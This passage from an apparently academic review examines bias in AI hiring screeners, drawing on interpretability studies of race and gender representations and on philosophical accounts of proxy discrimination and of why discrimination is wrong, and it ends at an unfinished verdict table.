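*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a related pattern in pairs of prompts that differed only in names associated with Black or White people. The model treated the two groups equally, but the difference between their activations grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 just before the last one. The activations also grew, and the difference was about 1% of their size both at the layer where it began to increase and at the layer where it peaked. Names leave traces in screener B's activations too, so researchers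 need evidence that such a difference can affect a decision before they call it a bias.

*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) considers the evidence inconclusive on how well internal measures predict biased behaviour in general. It notes that the strongest negative results came from static word embeddings, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context.

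The better evidence for hidden bias is behavioural. The models Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair in simple prompts but produced large gaps in realistic ones, so they must already have been capable of producing those gaps. An internal test would be valuable if it could identify such models before anyone found the prompt that exposed them. Karvonen and Marks tried this, and models whose simple decisions were affected by more race- and gender-related features seemed to become more biased later. But they had too few models to be confident, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

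### Stated race and implied race

Some of these studies stated an applicant's race and others only implied it. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, investigated whether models process the two kinds of cue in the same way. They didn't study hiring and worked mainly with clinical notes, some of which stated the patient's race while others mentioned only a language or a country of origin. They trained separate probes on the two kinds of note for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then looked for individual units in the last layers whose output pointed in the same direction as a probe, and examined which words those units made more likely.

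Units found through direct mentions tended to promote words for racial groups, such as "African" or "Asian", while those found through indirect mentions tended to promote the names of places, such as Haiti or Moscow. The two sets overlapped only partly, and the units differed between models.

To find out when models act on these cues, Hu and colleagues asked them to guess a patient's race from notes that mentioned it only indirectly. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then made the units associated with the wrong label count against it. Doing this with the units found through direct mentions corrected about 80% of these errors in Llama, 75% in Mistral and all of them in Qwen, although the Mistral and Qwen figures cover only 16 and 27 patients. The units found through indirect mentions had less effect, even though in Llama the indirect units for "Asian"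 were more active. A unit's activity is therefore a poor guide to its influence, and an auditor who listed the most active race-related units in a hiring model could choose the wrong ones.

The models' task in this experiment was to name a race, so it isn't surprising that units associated with racial terms affected the answer. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same units influence a diagnosis or a treatment, and we can't infer from this study that they would influence a job application.

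### Why the direction of bias varies

Most recent experiments point the same way, but not all of them do.

| Study | Models | How the prompt conveyed race or gender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | 8 | Names, pronouns or colleges | Favoured Black and female applicants in realistic prompts |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 7 | Mostly names and pronouns | Favoured Black and female applicants |
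| Wang and colleagues | 29 | Stated outright | Favoured Black and female applicants, penalised disabled ones |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | Names | One 2023 model favoured White and male applicants; newer ones favoured Black and female applicants or neither |
| Fuentes and Mueller | 3 | Names | No significant differences |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | 6 | Stated outright | Some advertisements lowered scores for female and non-White candidates |

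The last study varied the wording of the job advertisement. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and more cooperative language partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The models' small size, between 3 and 8 billion parameters, might explain these results, especially as the two small models in Nguyen and Tan's experiment also favoured White or Asian applicants.

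However, Wang and colleagues tested several post-trained models in the same range, and all of them favoured women. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, was also in the advertisement study. Gao and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama favoured Black names by 3.0 points, while a 70-billion-parameter one showed no clear gap. But the larger model was also released later, so age could explain the difference as well as size.

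The task probably matters more. In the advertisement study, the models rated how well a job suited a candidate, and stereotypes about who belongs in which job are directly relevant to that rating. Wang and colleagues instead asked which of two people to hire for a role with listed requirements. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also suggests that task framing and gendered language in job descriptions may affect the direction of bias. It contrasts a study of 22 models, nearly all of which preferred women, with one in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered framing of advertisements in male-dominated fields. Running the "cultural fit" advertisements on larger models would help separate the effects of wording and model size.

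Results may depend on how explicitly a prompt states a trait. A name leaves the model to infer race, and because names also signal other traits, a difference in how the model treats two names may not be entirely about race. An explicit label removes that uncertainty, but it may also make the model more likely to apply whatever it learned in post-training about how to treat the group. In the advertisement study, the researchers removed the labels in a follow-up test and concluded that the labels were the main cause of the differences. The disability penalty was measured only on résumés that state a disability outright. Real applicants often don't disclose one, and none of these experiments tested what happens when a screener has to infer it from something like a gap in employment.

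## When an internal feature stands for race

An employment gap can stand in for a disability, and screener C's mixture of postcode, college and clubs may stand in for race. Lawyers and computer scientists call such a feature a proxy, but they don't all mean the same thing. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares two claims. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is about how accurately someone could work out borrowers' race from their zip codes, which Tschantz calls capacity. The claim that a credit-scoring model *uses* zip code as a proxy for race is about how the model reaches its scores.

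C's quantity predicts race for 95% of applicants, so it has the capacity to act as a proxy, and changing it changes their scores, so C uses it. These findings don't settle whether C discriminates by proxy. So many features predict race to some degree that an auditor could go "proxy fishing", in Tschantz's phrase, and accuse nearly any model. Tschantz compares the main definitions of proxy discrimination, finds none uniquely correct and concludes that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. C is a hard case for most of these definitions, partly because its quantity combines several features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes a distinction between simple proxies, such as a postcode, and complex ones, where a set of features together tracks the trait.

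### Tracking race and affecting the decision

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use in a way that a computer can check. A program uses a proxy for a trait if one of its intermediate calculations is strongly associated with the trait and influences the output. Their main example is a bank that never records race but lends only in mostly White zip codes. To hide the pattern, the bank also offers loans to people who have shown little interest and probably won't accept. Its offers may then be unrelated to race, so an audit of outcomes finds nothing. The program still contains a step that sorts people by whether their zip code is mostly White.

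A different bank approves a list of zip codes, some mostly White and some mostly Black. It could have inferred race from zip codes, but race tells you nothing about which ones are on the list. Datta and colleagues don't want to accuse this bank, so their measure of association has to work in both directions. If *X* is the result of the intermediate calculation and *Z* is the trait, the measure is

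d(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [H(*X* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *X*)] / H(*X*, *Z*)

H(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about the result when the trait is known, H(*Z* | *X*) is the uncertainty about the trait when the result is known, and H(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 1 if the result and the trait each determine the other, and 0 if they are independent. Influence is the probability that a decision changes when researchers replace the result with a randomly chosen person's result and change nothing else. An auditor sets a minimum for each measure and looks for calculations that meet both.

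To apply this to the screeners, suppose again that 90% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants have names that give *r* = 1. Suppose also that C's quantity takes only two values and is wrong equally often for both groups, and that *r* accounts for all of A's gap and the mixture for all of C's.

| Intermediate calculation | Association with race | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A: *r*, from the name | 0.36 | 0.06 |
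| B: *r*, from the name | 0.36 | 0 |
| B: whether the employment record is long enough | 0.004 | 0.46 |
| C: the mixture | 0.55 | 0.06 |

With minimums of 0.3 and 0.05, an auditor would find proxy use in A and C but not in B. If the auditor raised the first minimum to 0.5, only C would fail. Even A, the screener that sorts applicants by racially distinctive names, would pass, because names are a worse guide to race than C's mixture.

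The measure also depends on how finely a calculation divides people. If C's quantity took 16 values instead of two, with eight replacing each of the original values, it could predict race just as well, but its association would fall to 0.17 because race wouldn't predict which of the eight values an applicant had. Datta and colleagues want the measure to work this way because, if only the last digit of a zip code tracked race, they would want to identify that digit as the proxy and not the whole code. But a network may never reduce a detailed quantity like C's to the two-valued part that tracks race.

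Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of "using race" based purely on what a model does with its inputs can meet four reasonable requirements. The definition should count a model as using race if race is an input that affects the output, and as not using race if all its inputs are unrelated to race. Replacing the race input with one that predicts race perfectly shouldn't change the classification, and neither should adding an input that the model ignores.

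A model that rejects people whose race differs from the usual one in their postcode shows the conflict. It uses race, because changing only an applicant's race can change the decision. In a completely segregated city, an engineer could replace the race input with a lookup from the postcode, and by the second requirement the model would still be using race. But the looked-up race would always be the usual one for the postcode, so the model would accept everyone whatever their postcode, and by the last two requirements it would not be using race.

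The definition avoids the contradiction by looking at how a program calculates its answers. Two models that give the same answer for every possible applicant can therefore be classified differently. Someone who cares only about outcomes will see this as a flaw, but someone who objects to the grounds of a decision may see it as the purpose of the definition.

Datta and colleagues designed their detection method for models such as decision trees and regressions, whose steps people can list. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson extended the idea to weighted sums in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) and showed how to find proxies efficiently. A neural network has far more calculations that could be proxies, and a probe may compute a weighted sum that the network itself never does. The method can also miss many different proxies that each have a weak influence but together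 have a strong one.

Proxy use under this definition doesn't imply that anyone did anything wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that question to a "normative judgment oracle", which in practice means people. They note that US law doesn't treat hairstyle as a proxy even when it correlates strongly with race, and that an employer can sometimes justify using a proxy as a business necessity.

### Predicting only through race

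The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz add a condition, which the law professor Deborah Hellman explains in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025). On their view, a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with that attribute. Hellman borrows their example of a life insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information. The insurer's model learns that members of a Facebook support group for a genetic disease tend to make more claims. Membership predicts claims only because members are more likely to carry the gene, so membership is a proxy for the gene.

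This case is awkward for Datta and colleagues. Suppose 1% of people carry the gene, a tenth of the carriers join the group and nobody else does. Every member is then a carrier, but the two-way association is only 0.08 because most carriers aren't members. An auditor using any of the minimums above would miss the connection.

Prince and Schwarcz's account has trouble with another of Hellman's cases. A bank's model has no data on race and uses zip codes to predict who will repay. As a result, it disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Many people would call zip code a proxy for race here, but on this account it is not one. Zip codes also track wealth and income, so they would help predict repayment even among borrowers of the same race.

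Whether C passes the test depends on what it learned to predict. Suppose it learned from the decisions of managers who interviewed 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, regardless of college, postcode or clubs. Within each racial group, C's quantity would not help predict those decisions, so it would be a proxy. If C learned instead from performance reviews, and graduates of certain colleges got slightly better reviews in both groups, the quantity would not be a proxy, even if training produced exactly the same weights. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* criticises this kind of definition for tying the verdict to a particular prediction task and ignoring the feature's overall relationship to the group.

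That dependence may be acceptable, since the question is whether a feature stands for race in a particular decision. The word "only" is a bigger problem, because it excludes from the definition a college that adds almost nothing to the prediction beyond what it reveals about race.

### Proxies that someone chose

Before machine learning, "proxy discrimination" had a narrower meaning. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), US lawyers used the term for intentional discrimination, in which someone chose a feature because it was associated with a protected group. A clear example is a misogynist who adopts a height rule to keep women out. The US Supreme Court has taken a similar view of laws that disadvantage women.

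Hellman points out that on an intention-based account, neither the Facebook group nor the zip codes are proxies, and machine learning would involve hardly any proxies. C's developers never asked for anything that tracked race. If they discovered the 95% figure and kept selling the product, they would know what C's quantity did, but they might keep it for its accuracy and merely tolerate the effect on Black applicants. So the account can explain what is wrong with a deliberate pretext, but it doesn't help with a feature that a network found by itself.

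### Bias that no component represents

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson thinks that neither intentions nor correlations explain what makes something a proxy. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), Johnson first argued that a system can be biased without representing the bias anywhere. Suppose a program guesses whether someone is good with computers. It finds the five people in its training data who are closest in age and gives the person the label that most of them have. If the older people in the data are mostly bad with computers, the program will label a new older person the same way. The program only calculates distances and contains no rule that older people are bad with computers. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

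The median Fox News viewer was 65 in 2016, so if the program is given people's trust in Fox News instead of their age, it still tends to label older people as bad with computers. Johnson thinks people can work the same way. One man helps his older colleague Jan join a video call because he believes older people struggle with technology. Another sincerely denies believing this but, like the program, reacts to Jan based on her similarity to people he has met. A third notices only that she trusts Fox News.

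This argument is a good reason not to declare a network unbiased just because it contains no stored stereotype. Screener A has a number for race and gives it a weight of −2, but no part of it represents the claim that Black applicants are worse workers. The argument doesn't show that the bias is undetectable, though. Researchers can detect it in the first version of the program, where changing someone's age changes the answer. The second version has no age to change, so they have to decide whether trust in Fox News stands for it. C presents the same difficulty with race.

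### Proxies with a history

Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025) argues that a proxy is about race because of its history. Its subtitle says that proxies "aren't intentional; they're intentional", meaning that nobody has to choose a proxy deliberately, but it is still intentional in the philosopher's sense of being about something. As Hellman quotes the definition, the feature picks out the people it does because of a causal chain "initiated by acts of discrimination directed toward members of those protected classes".

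Zip codes fit Johnson's account well. They pick out Black borrowers partly because landlords, lenders and governments kept Black families out of other neighbourhoods. The Facebook group doesn't fit, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. Much of the history that matters on Johnson's account happened before anyone built the model, whereas teleosemantics bases a state's content on how evolution or training shaped the system.

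The account conflicts with the tests that researchers use. On Hellman's reading, a proxy need not currently correlate with the trait, and Johnson calls the focus on correlation a "red herring". Suppose lenders once refused to lend in a district because Black families lived there. Houses fell into disrepair, later owners defaulted more often, and a model trained on those defaults learned to give applicants from that postcode lower scores. People have since moved, and the district now has the same racial mix as the rest of the city.

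In this case, a probe on the model's postcode feature would predict applicants' race no better than guessing. The association that Datta and colleagues measure would be zero, and the feature would fail Harding's information criterion, but it would still be a proxy for race on Johnson's account. Researchers could intervene on the model to establish that the score depends on the postcode, but the rest of the evidence would be in old lending maps and property records. Conversely, a probe could predict race perfectly from a feature that isn't a proxy, if the pattern behind it had arisen without discrimination.

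The tests may not be at fault here. A White family who moved into the district gets the same penalty as the Black family next door. Both can complain that an old injustice is keeping them from getting a loan, but it would be strange to say that the model treats the White family worse because of race, or that it treats the Black family worse than the White one. A feature's history can explain how past discrimination still causes harm without showing whom the model discriminates against now.

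The account is also very broad. B's Black applicants have shorter employment records, probably in part because earlier employers discriminated against them. If so, years of continuous employment is a proxy for race, and B uses a proxy just as C does. Johnson had already discussed a similar case in 2020. Women write about 14–16% of papers in philosophy journals but make up about 25% of philosophy faculty, so a hiring committee that counts publications disadvantages women. Johnson concluded that the best available predictors will often be proxies, and that a committee that avoids them all may choose less accurately by its own standards. Anyone who agrees must either find another way to distinguish B from C or accept that they are alike.

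### What the word is for

Hellman doubts that examples like these can show which account is right, because people use "proxy" for several relationships and each account describes one of them. Hellman thinks that when we ask whether zip code is a proxy for race, we usually want to know whether to treat a decision based on zip code as if it were based on race. Hellman suspects that Johnson is answering that question too, since Johnson treats the feeling that a case is "morally dubious" as evidence that it involves a proxy.

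What counts as a proxy in this sense depends on the context. If a club lets absent members vote by proxy and Sarah signs a form appointing Paul, he is her proxy whether or not his opinions correlate with hers. If the club's president could appoint anyone to vote for Sarah, that person would be her proxy under the rules, but the club shouldn't treat that person's vote as hers, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own choice. Hellman argues that what counts as a proxy in discrimination depends on what discrimination is and on why the law protects some attributes and not others.

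The dispute about what discrimination is concerns what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. Suppose Jack rejects Jamal and hires Jane. He sincerely considers race irrelevant, but Jamal's race has unconsciously led him to see Jamal as less qualified. Jack has discriminated if "because of" means that race caused the worse treatment, but not if it means that race was his reason. Requiring race to be the reason would mean that almost no use of a proxy in machine learning counts as discrimination, unless a person told the system to find proxies. Hellman mentions that one could avoid this result by arguing that some processes in a model are enough like acting for a reason, but doesn't pursue the argument.

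Hellman thinks that causes are what matter, but that doesn't rule out any of the accounts of proxies, so Hellman also has to explain why race is protected. Hellman's explanation is that treating people differently by race is especially likely to express that they are inferior. On this view, a feature is a proxy for race if race helps to cause it and using it expresses much the same thing as using race. Similarly, marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as marking down women. Zip codes are a borderline case, because people still associate them with racist lending. A university that prefers students whose parents didn't go to college, in order to admit more Black and Latino students, isn't using a proxy, because the preference doesn't demean anybody.

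Hellman's account works better for C's individual cues than for their combination. If C marks down graduates of Howard, the case is similar to the Wellesley one. But suppose C combines 300 weak cues, none of which anyone associates with race. The combination would have no public meaning, however well it predicted race, and it's hard to see what using it would express. C might then be cleared under Hellman's account because the combination is obscure. Someone could reply that using the cues acquires a meaning once people discover that together they predict race, but then the same calculation would become a proxy only after an audit.

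On Hellman's approach, a "proxy" is a feature that we should treat as race. Nobody can then argue that C discriminates by race on the grounds that it uses a proxy, because they would have to show that we should treat C's quantity as race before they could call it a proxy.

### Whether race can be isolated as a cause

Most of these accounts assume that race can be a cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, report that social scientists and some Supreme Court Justices go further and define disparate treatment by race as an outcome that race caused. Many philosophers and social scientists also think that race is socially constructed, and it is difficult to hold both views:

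1. Race caused an applicant's rejection only if she would have done better had her race been different and everything else, apart from the effects of race, been the same.
2. This comparison makes sense only if race could change without changing anything except its effects. A causal model in which each variable can change separately like this has a property called modularity.
3. If race is a social position, then being Black in the United States partly *consists in* facts about where Black people tend to live, which schools they can attend and how others treat them.
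4. Changing someone's race would then change some of these facts by definition, and not by causing them to change.
5. So there is no comparison in which race differs and everything else stays the same.

Hu (2026), in *Racial difference and difference-making*, describes a tension in current social science. Most scholars think social differences define race, but on the leading theories of causation, a cause makes a difference when other conditions are equal. If social differences do define race, asking how someone would have fared as a member of another race under the same social conditions is like asking how a widow would have fared if she had not been a widow but her husband had still died.

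One response is that the cause is the *perception* of race. An employer can see a Black applicant or a White applicant with the same qualifications, so perception seems easier to isolate than race itself. Hellman's definition of discrimination also refers to perception. But it is hard to say what the employer perceives. If seeing someone as Black includes making assumptions about her neighbourhood and schooling, then changing the perception changes those assumptions too, and perception is also hard to isolate.

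Part of the problem disappears for a neural network. Researchers can set *r* in screener A to any value and leave every other number at that layer alone, so the inside of the network is fully modular. They can do the same with C's quantity, but they can't tell from the arithmetic whether changing that quantity amounts to changing race.

### Acting on what race consists in

Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, argues that it is a mistake to search for the right causal path from race to a feature. On the view Hu calls "thick constructivist", a race is a social position that people occupy because of particular physical traits, and certain statistical regularities mark out that position. Some correlations with race are therefore part of what race is, so acting on them is acting on race.

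If the regularities include living in certain postcodes, attending certain colleges and belonging to certain clubs, then C acts on race itself rather than a proxy, whatever its developers intended. This is the most direct argument for treating C like A. It also explains why blocking the name, or any other single signal, wouldn't stop a model from using race.

The answer then depends on which correlations constitute race. An insecure place in the labour market could easily be one of them. If it is, B acts on race too. Hu might accept that, but then an employer who counts years of experience and one who marks down Black-sounding names would both be acting on race, and something else would have to explain the difference between them. White applicants whom C's quantity classes with Black ones also raise a question. They lack the physical traits that Hu's definition requires, so C treats them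 as if they held a social position that they don't hold.

Hellman thinks it often won't matter in practice whether a feature is part of a protected attribute or only a proxy for it. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, we should treat this as disability discrimination either way. Hellman concedes that some features may be part of race on Hu's view but not count as proxies on other accounts. B's employment record could be one of them.

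### Race as an abstraction

The philosophers Milan Mossé, Kara Schechtman, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard offer a way to keep the causal claim without denying that race is socially constructed. They treat race as a high-level summary of more detailed features, using causal abstraction, a method for relating a detailed causal model to a simpler one. Distributed alignment search, which Nguyen and Tan used on Gemma, is also based on causal abstraction.

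Take a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. The detailed model has a variable for the exact shade, such as scarlet, crimson, navy or cyan. The simpler model has a variable for whether the object is red. An *alignment* specifies which detailed variables make up each high-level variable, and which of their values correspond to which high-level value. Here, shade makes up colour, and scarlet and crimson count as red while navy and cyan don't. Write τ for this translation. The alignment is *causally consistent* if changing the details and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the simpler model:

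τ(result of setting the shade to *s*) = result of setting the colour to τ(*s*)

If we set the shade to crimson, the bird pecks. Crimson translates to red in the simpler model, and setting the colour to red there also makes the bird peck. The two models agree in this way for every other shade, so we can say that the bird pecked because the object was red. If the bird pecked at scarlet but not at crimson, the result of setting the colour to red would depend on the shade, and "red" would be the wrong variable for explaining what the bird does.

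To apply this to race, researchers specify which detailed features constitute it. Changing race means changing those features together, and no feature can belong both to race and to another high-level variable, such as qualifications. This restores modularity, because researchers no longer have to hold a constituent of race fixed while changing race. Features left outside the alignment aren't part of race, though they may still be effects of it.

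Suppose screener C computes *e* − (*p* + *c* + *k*), where *p*, *c* and *k* are each 1 if the applicant's postcode, college or clubs, respectively, are more common among Black applicants, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who scores above 5 gets an interview. Changing an applicant's race has no effect on C's score if the alignment makes race consist only of skin colour and name, but it can stop the applicant from getting an interview if race consists of postcode, college and clubs. So people who disagree about whether C discriminates by race may disagree only about the alignment.

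Causal consistency can rule out some of these alignments. Suppose researchers count an applicant as Black if at least two of the three numbers are 1. Take a White applicant with *e* = 7.5 and all three numbers at 0. Changing two of them to 1 would give her a score of 5.5 and an interview, but changing all three would give her 4.5 and a rejection. Both changes make her Black under this alignment, so "Would C have interviewed her if she had been Black?" has two answers. Like the bird that pecks only at scarlet, C responds to something finer than the proposed variable, and it is more accurate to say that C responds to how many of the three markers an applicant has.

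But an alignment can pass this test and still be implausible. If race consisted only of *p*, changing it would always lower the score by exactly 1, which is consistent, yet few people would accept that a person's race is her postcode. Consistency also doesn't depend on the variables' names, since renaming the number of markers "social class" would leave every calculation the same.

Mossé and colleagues present their framework as a way to make such assumptions explicit, so that people can challenge them on empirical or moral grounds. This answers the objection that causal claims about race make no sense, but it doesn't refute Hu, whose view supplies one possible alignment. Hu could fairly reply that choosing the alignment was always the difficult part.

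### Labelling a direction "race"

Researchers who find a direction in a network's activations and label it "race" have chosen an alignment, usually without saying so. They make much of that choice when they pick the labels and examples used to find the direction. Gichoya and colleagues used patients' self-reported race, Nguyen and Tan used names, and Wang and colleagues put the word for a race on each résumé. A person's racial identity, the race people associate with her name and the word on her résumé can differ, and a network may respond to one and not the others.

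The choice also affects how researchers interpret an intervention. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised their race direction, language models mostly stopped favouring applicants from the alumni networks of historically Black colleges. If attending such a college is part of what race is, the edit removed race and nothing else. If it is a qualification that correlates with race, the edit may have removed more than race. Harding's control condition, which requires other traits to stay unchanged, doesn't settle this, because researchers first have to decide which traits count as separate from race. The earlier verdict that B doesn't use race depended on treating the employment record as separate.

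Researchers could state their alignment and then test it by changing race in several ways, such as swapping the name, stating a different race or changing the college, and checking whether each change has the same effect on the decision. Nguyen and Tan's subspace, which they found using names, would probably fail this test, because it had no special advantage in reducing bias when a prompt stated race outright.

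If the employer labels C's quantity "educational and social background" and a rejected applicant labels it "race", they will have to argue about whether an applicant's college and neighbourhood are part of her race, qualifications for the job, or both. If the answer is both, they can't use Mossé and colleagues' framework as it stands, because it doesn't allow one feature to belong to two variables.

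## Which theories of discrimination care about what a model represents

Even if the employer admits that C's quantity stands for race, the rejected applicant still has to explain why that makes her rejection wrong. Philosophers offer competing explanations, some about the discriminator's state of mind and others about what the decision means or does to people. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander traced an important part of the wrong to the mistaken judgment that some people have less moral worth than others in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong?* (1992). Alexander later found none of the explanations persuasive, including that one, in *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?* (2016).

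To compare the explanations, assume that nobody who built or uses the three screeners dislikes Black people or has looked inside the networks. Screener A, however, learned its penalty from the decisions of managers who marked Black applicants down.

### Prejudice and ill will

In *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, Arneson (2006) holds that discrimination is wrong in itself when someone treats a person differently out of "unwarranted animus or prejudice" against people of that type. A belief is prejudiced if the person was culpably careless in forming it, even if it is true. Someone who has nothing against Korean Americans, but lazily absorbs negative ideas about them and acts on those ideas, discriminates wrongfully. Arneson offers this as the best account for people who believe in moral rights and constraints, but does not ultimately endorse that framework.

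Garcia (2018), in *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis*, also requires a bad attitude, such as ill will, contempt or cold indifference. Garcia holds that only a person, or a group of people acting together, can discriminate. Rules and systems discriminate only in the sense that people use them to discriminate, and Garcia readily concludes that there is no such thing as indirect racial discrimination. Race must also be the discriminator's *ground* for acting, which is more than a cause. For example, striking a match causes it to light, but isn't the match's reason for lighting.

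The number *r* lowers A's scores in much the same way. Nothing in A dislikes anyone, and finding something more sinister inside the network wouldn't change that. A language model that predicts what a bigoted character will say next may well have to represent contempt, as a historian of segregation does, but representing contempt isn't the same as feeling it. On these accounts, a model could be the wrongdoer only if the system as a whole had attitudes towards people, which nobody can establish by probing or editing one component.

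Any wrong must therefore lie with people, and the network's weights are poor evidence of it. Suppose an engineer who dislikes Black people writes A's two-point penalty by hand, while an automatic training procedure at another company produces the same penalty. The two networks are identical, but only the engineer has acted from animus. An employer who picks B because it will keep Black people out also acts from animus, even though B doesn't use names. The inside of a model can still be evidence about its makers, since a hand-written penalty is hard to explain innocently.

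The difficult case for these accounts is an employer who uses A in good faith. Arneson's point about lazy beliefs doesn't apply, because the employer's careless belief is about software, not about Black people. Arneson discusses a similar case, a segregated society in which nobody is prejudiced but everyone finds it profitable to hire Black people only for menial jobs. Arneson accepts that these people are not wrongful discriminators, and that they only act as though they were while harming others unfairly. That would also fairly describe the employer's state of mind, but it leaves out the applicant's complaint. She was denied an interview because of her race, and she can object to that whatever the employer believed.

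The verdict can change if the employer learns of the penalty and keeps using A. Garcia argues that people who do something they expect to harm a disadvantaged group may be showing disregard for its members. But an employer who learned about B's racial gap and didn't care could show the same disregard, so the complaint doesn't depend on A's use of race.

### Due weight in deliberation

In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it manifests disrespect for someone's personhood, which involves both equality and autonomy. Roughly, decision-makers respect people as equals by giving everyone's interests the same weight, and respect their autonomy by taking account of what they have made of their lives. Eidelson (2013) makes clear in *Treating People as Individuals* that this doesn't rule out generalising about people.

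Eidelson also ties the concept of discrimination to ascribing a property to some people and not to others. If *r* ascribes race to applicants, that could help make A's decisions discriminatory, but it wouldn't make them wrong. A screener can't give anybody's interests too little weight, because it doesn't weigh interests at all, but the people who decide to rely on it can.

One difference inside a network might still seem relevant here. A interviews anyone for whom *e* − 2*r* is above 5, and a network could apply that rule in either of these ways:

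- Estimated ability = *e* − 2*r*; interview if the estimate is above 5
- Estimated ability = *e*; interview if the estimate is above 5 + 2*r*

A manager who followed the upper rule would underestimate Black applicants, while one who followed the lower rule would rate them accurately but demand more of them, which looks more like giving their interests less weight. In *Private Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen draws a similar distinction between cognitive discrimination, which occurs in how people form beliefs, and noncognitive discrimination, which can come from a simple desire not to deal with a group.

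Researchers could tell the two networks apart if the estimate also affected something else, such as a suggested salary. But they would learn little about whether anyone respected the applicants. Training rewards a network for matching the managers' decisions, and both rules match them equally well, so the network could have learned either one whatever the managers were thinking.

### Demeaning treatment

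Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as unworthy of equal concern. A school principal who seats pupils in the hall by the first letter of their surnames does nothing wrong, but seating Black pupils on one side and White pupils on the other demeans the Black pupils because of the country's history, even if the principal's purpose is just as innocent.

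The inside of a model matters more on this account, because it determines what the employer is penalising. Model A marks people down for having distinctively Black names, which is demeaning whatever anyone at the company thinks. Penalising a gap in employment has no comparable racial meaning, though it might have a comparable meaning for people who have been ill. The verdict on model C is unclear, because the obscure combination of cues it uses may have no public meaning.

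In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, Sahlgren (2020) applies a modified version of Eidelson's theory to algorithms, and explains the wrong by the harm they do, the demeaning message they express and the stigma they reinforce. Sahlgren concludes that algorithmic discrimination may, in limited cases, be morally neutral if nobody finds out about it. This would give a company a reason to hide what its model does. Sahlgren answers that transparency is necessary for other things that matter morally, such as trust and accountability. A simpler answer in A's case is that the rejected applicants miss out on interviews whether or not anyone finds out why.

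### Deliberative freedom and equal standing

Discrimination can also fail to treat people as equals by adding to the subordination of their group. Moreau, in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, accepts this but thinks the explanation is incomplete. When a Colorado baker refused to make a wedding cake for two men, another bakery gave them one for free, but they still felt wronged. Moreau suggests this was because the refusal had made their sexual orientation something they had to think about when buying a cake.

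Deliberative freedom is the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as costs, and without having those traits "always before one's eyes". People don't have a right to every such freedom. For example, a woman whose religion requires an expensive pilgrimage can't demand that others pay for it. A person's right to a particular freedom depends partly on whether the costs come from her own choices or from other people's assumptions about her, and partly on the interests of everyone else affected.

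A penalizes applicants for having distinctively Black names. An applicant who knew this might consider applying under a different name, but Moreau also counts it as a loss of deliberative freedom when an applicant who didn't know loses a real opportunity. C penalizes applicants for where they live, where they studied and which clubs they join, and moving house is harder than changing a name. If C learned this from managers' assumptions about Black applicants, those applicants have a strong complaint. B penalizes breaks in employment, and whether an applicant has a right to be free of that penalty depends on why she took the break and how much the job requires unbroken service.

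Moreau's account gives us a reason to find out which traits lower a score and whose assumptions the model has learned. It doesn't require the model to contain anything we could label "race".

### Harm

Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that direct discrimination "involves representing" people as members of a group, but thinks this only determines what kind of discrimination it is. In his view, whether it is wrong depends on harm, and a harm counts for more if it falls on someone who is badly off or deserves better.

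On this view B could be worse than A. Suppose that each screener causes 100 Black applicants to miss out on an interview, that each of these applicants loses one unit of well-being, and that a loss to someone badly off counts double. If half of the applicants who lose out because of A are badly off, the total weighted loss is 50 + 2 × 50 = 150. B turns away people with broken employment records, so perhaps 90 of its 100 are badly off, and the total is 10 + 2 × 90 = 190.

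Publicity could reverse the order. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that treating one Black person as inferior can spread stigma that harms others who were never involved. News of A's penalty would probably do more of this harm than news of B's criterion. But the harm would come from what people came to believe about the model, so a false rumour about B could do just as much.

Garcia objects that harm-based accounts make the wrongness of discrimination depend too much on luck. An act of racist violence might provoke a backlash that reduces racial disadvantage, and it would be odd if that stopped the act from being wrongful discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that discrimination with good enough effects isn't wrong, but says we can usually still criticise the discriminator's reasoning or character. That reply doesn't work for A, which has no character to criticise, so we again have to criticise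 the people who use it.

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, also judge algorithms by their effects, but on society as a whole. They argue that the right test is whether using an algorithm worsens or reduces existing racial inequality, not whether its error rates are equal. That test could count against all three screeners.

### Verdicts on the three screeners

| Account | A | B | C | What inside the model could change the verdict |
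|---|---|---|---|---|
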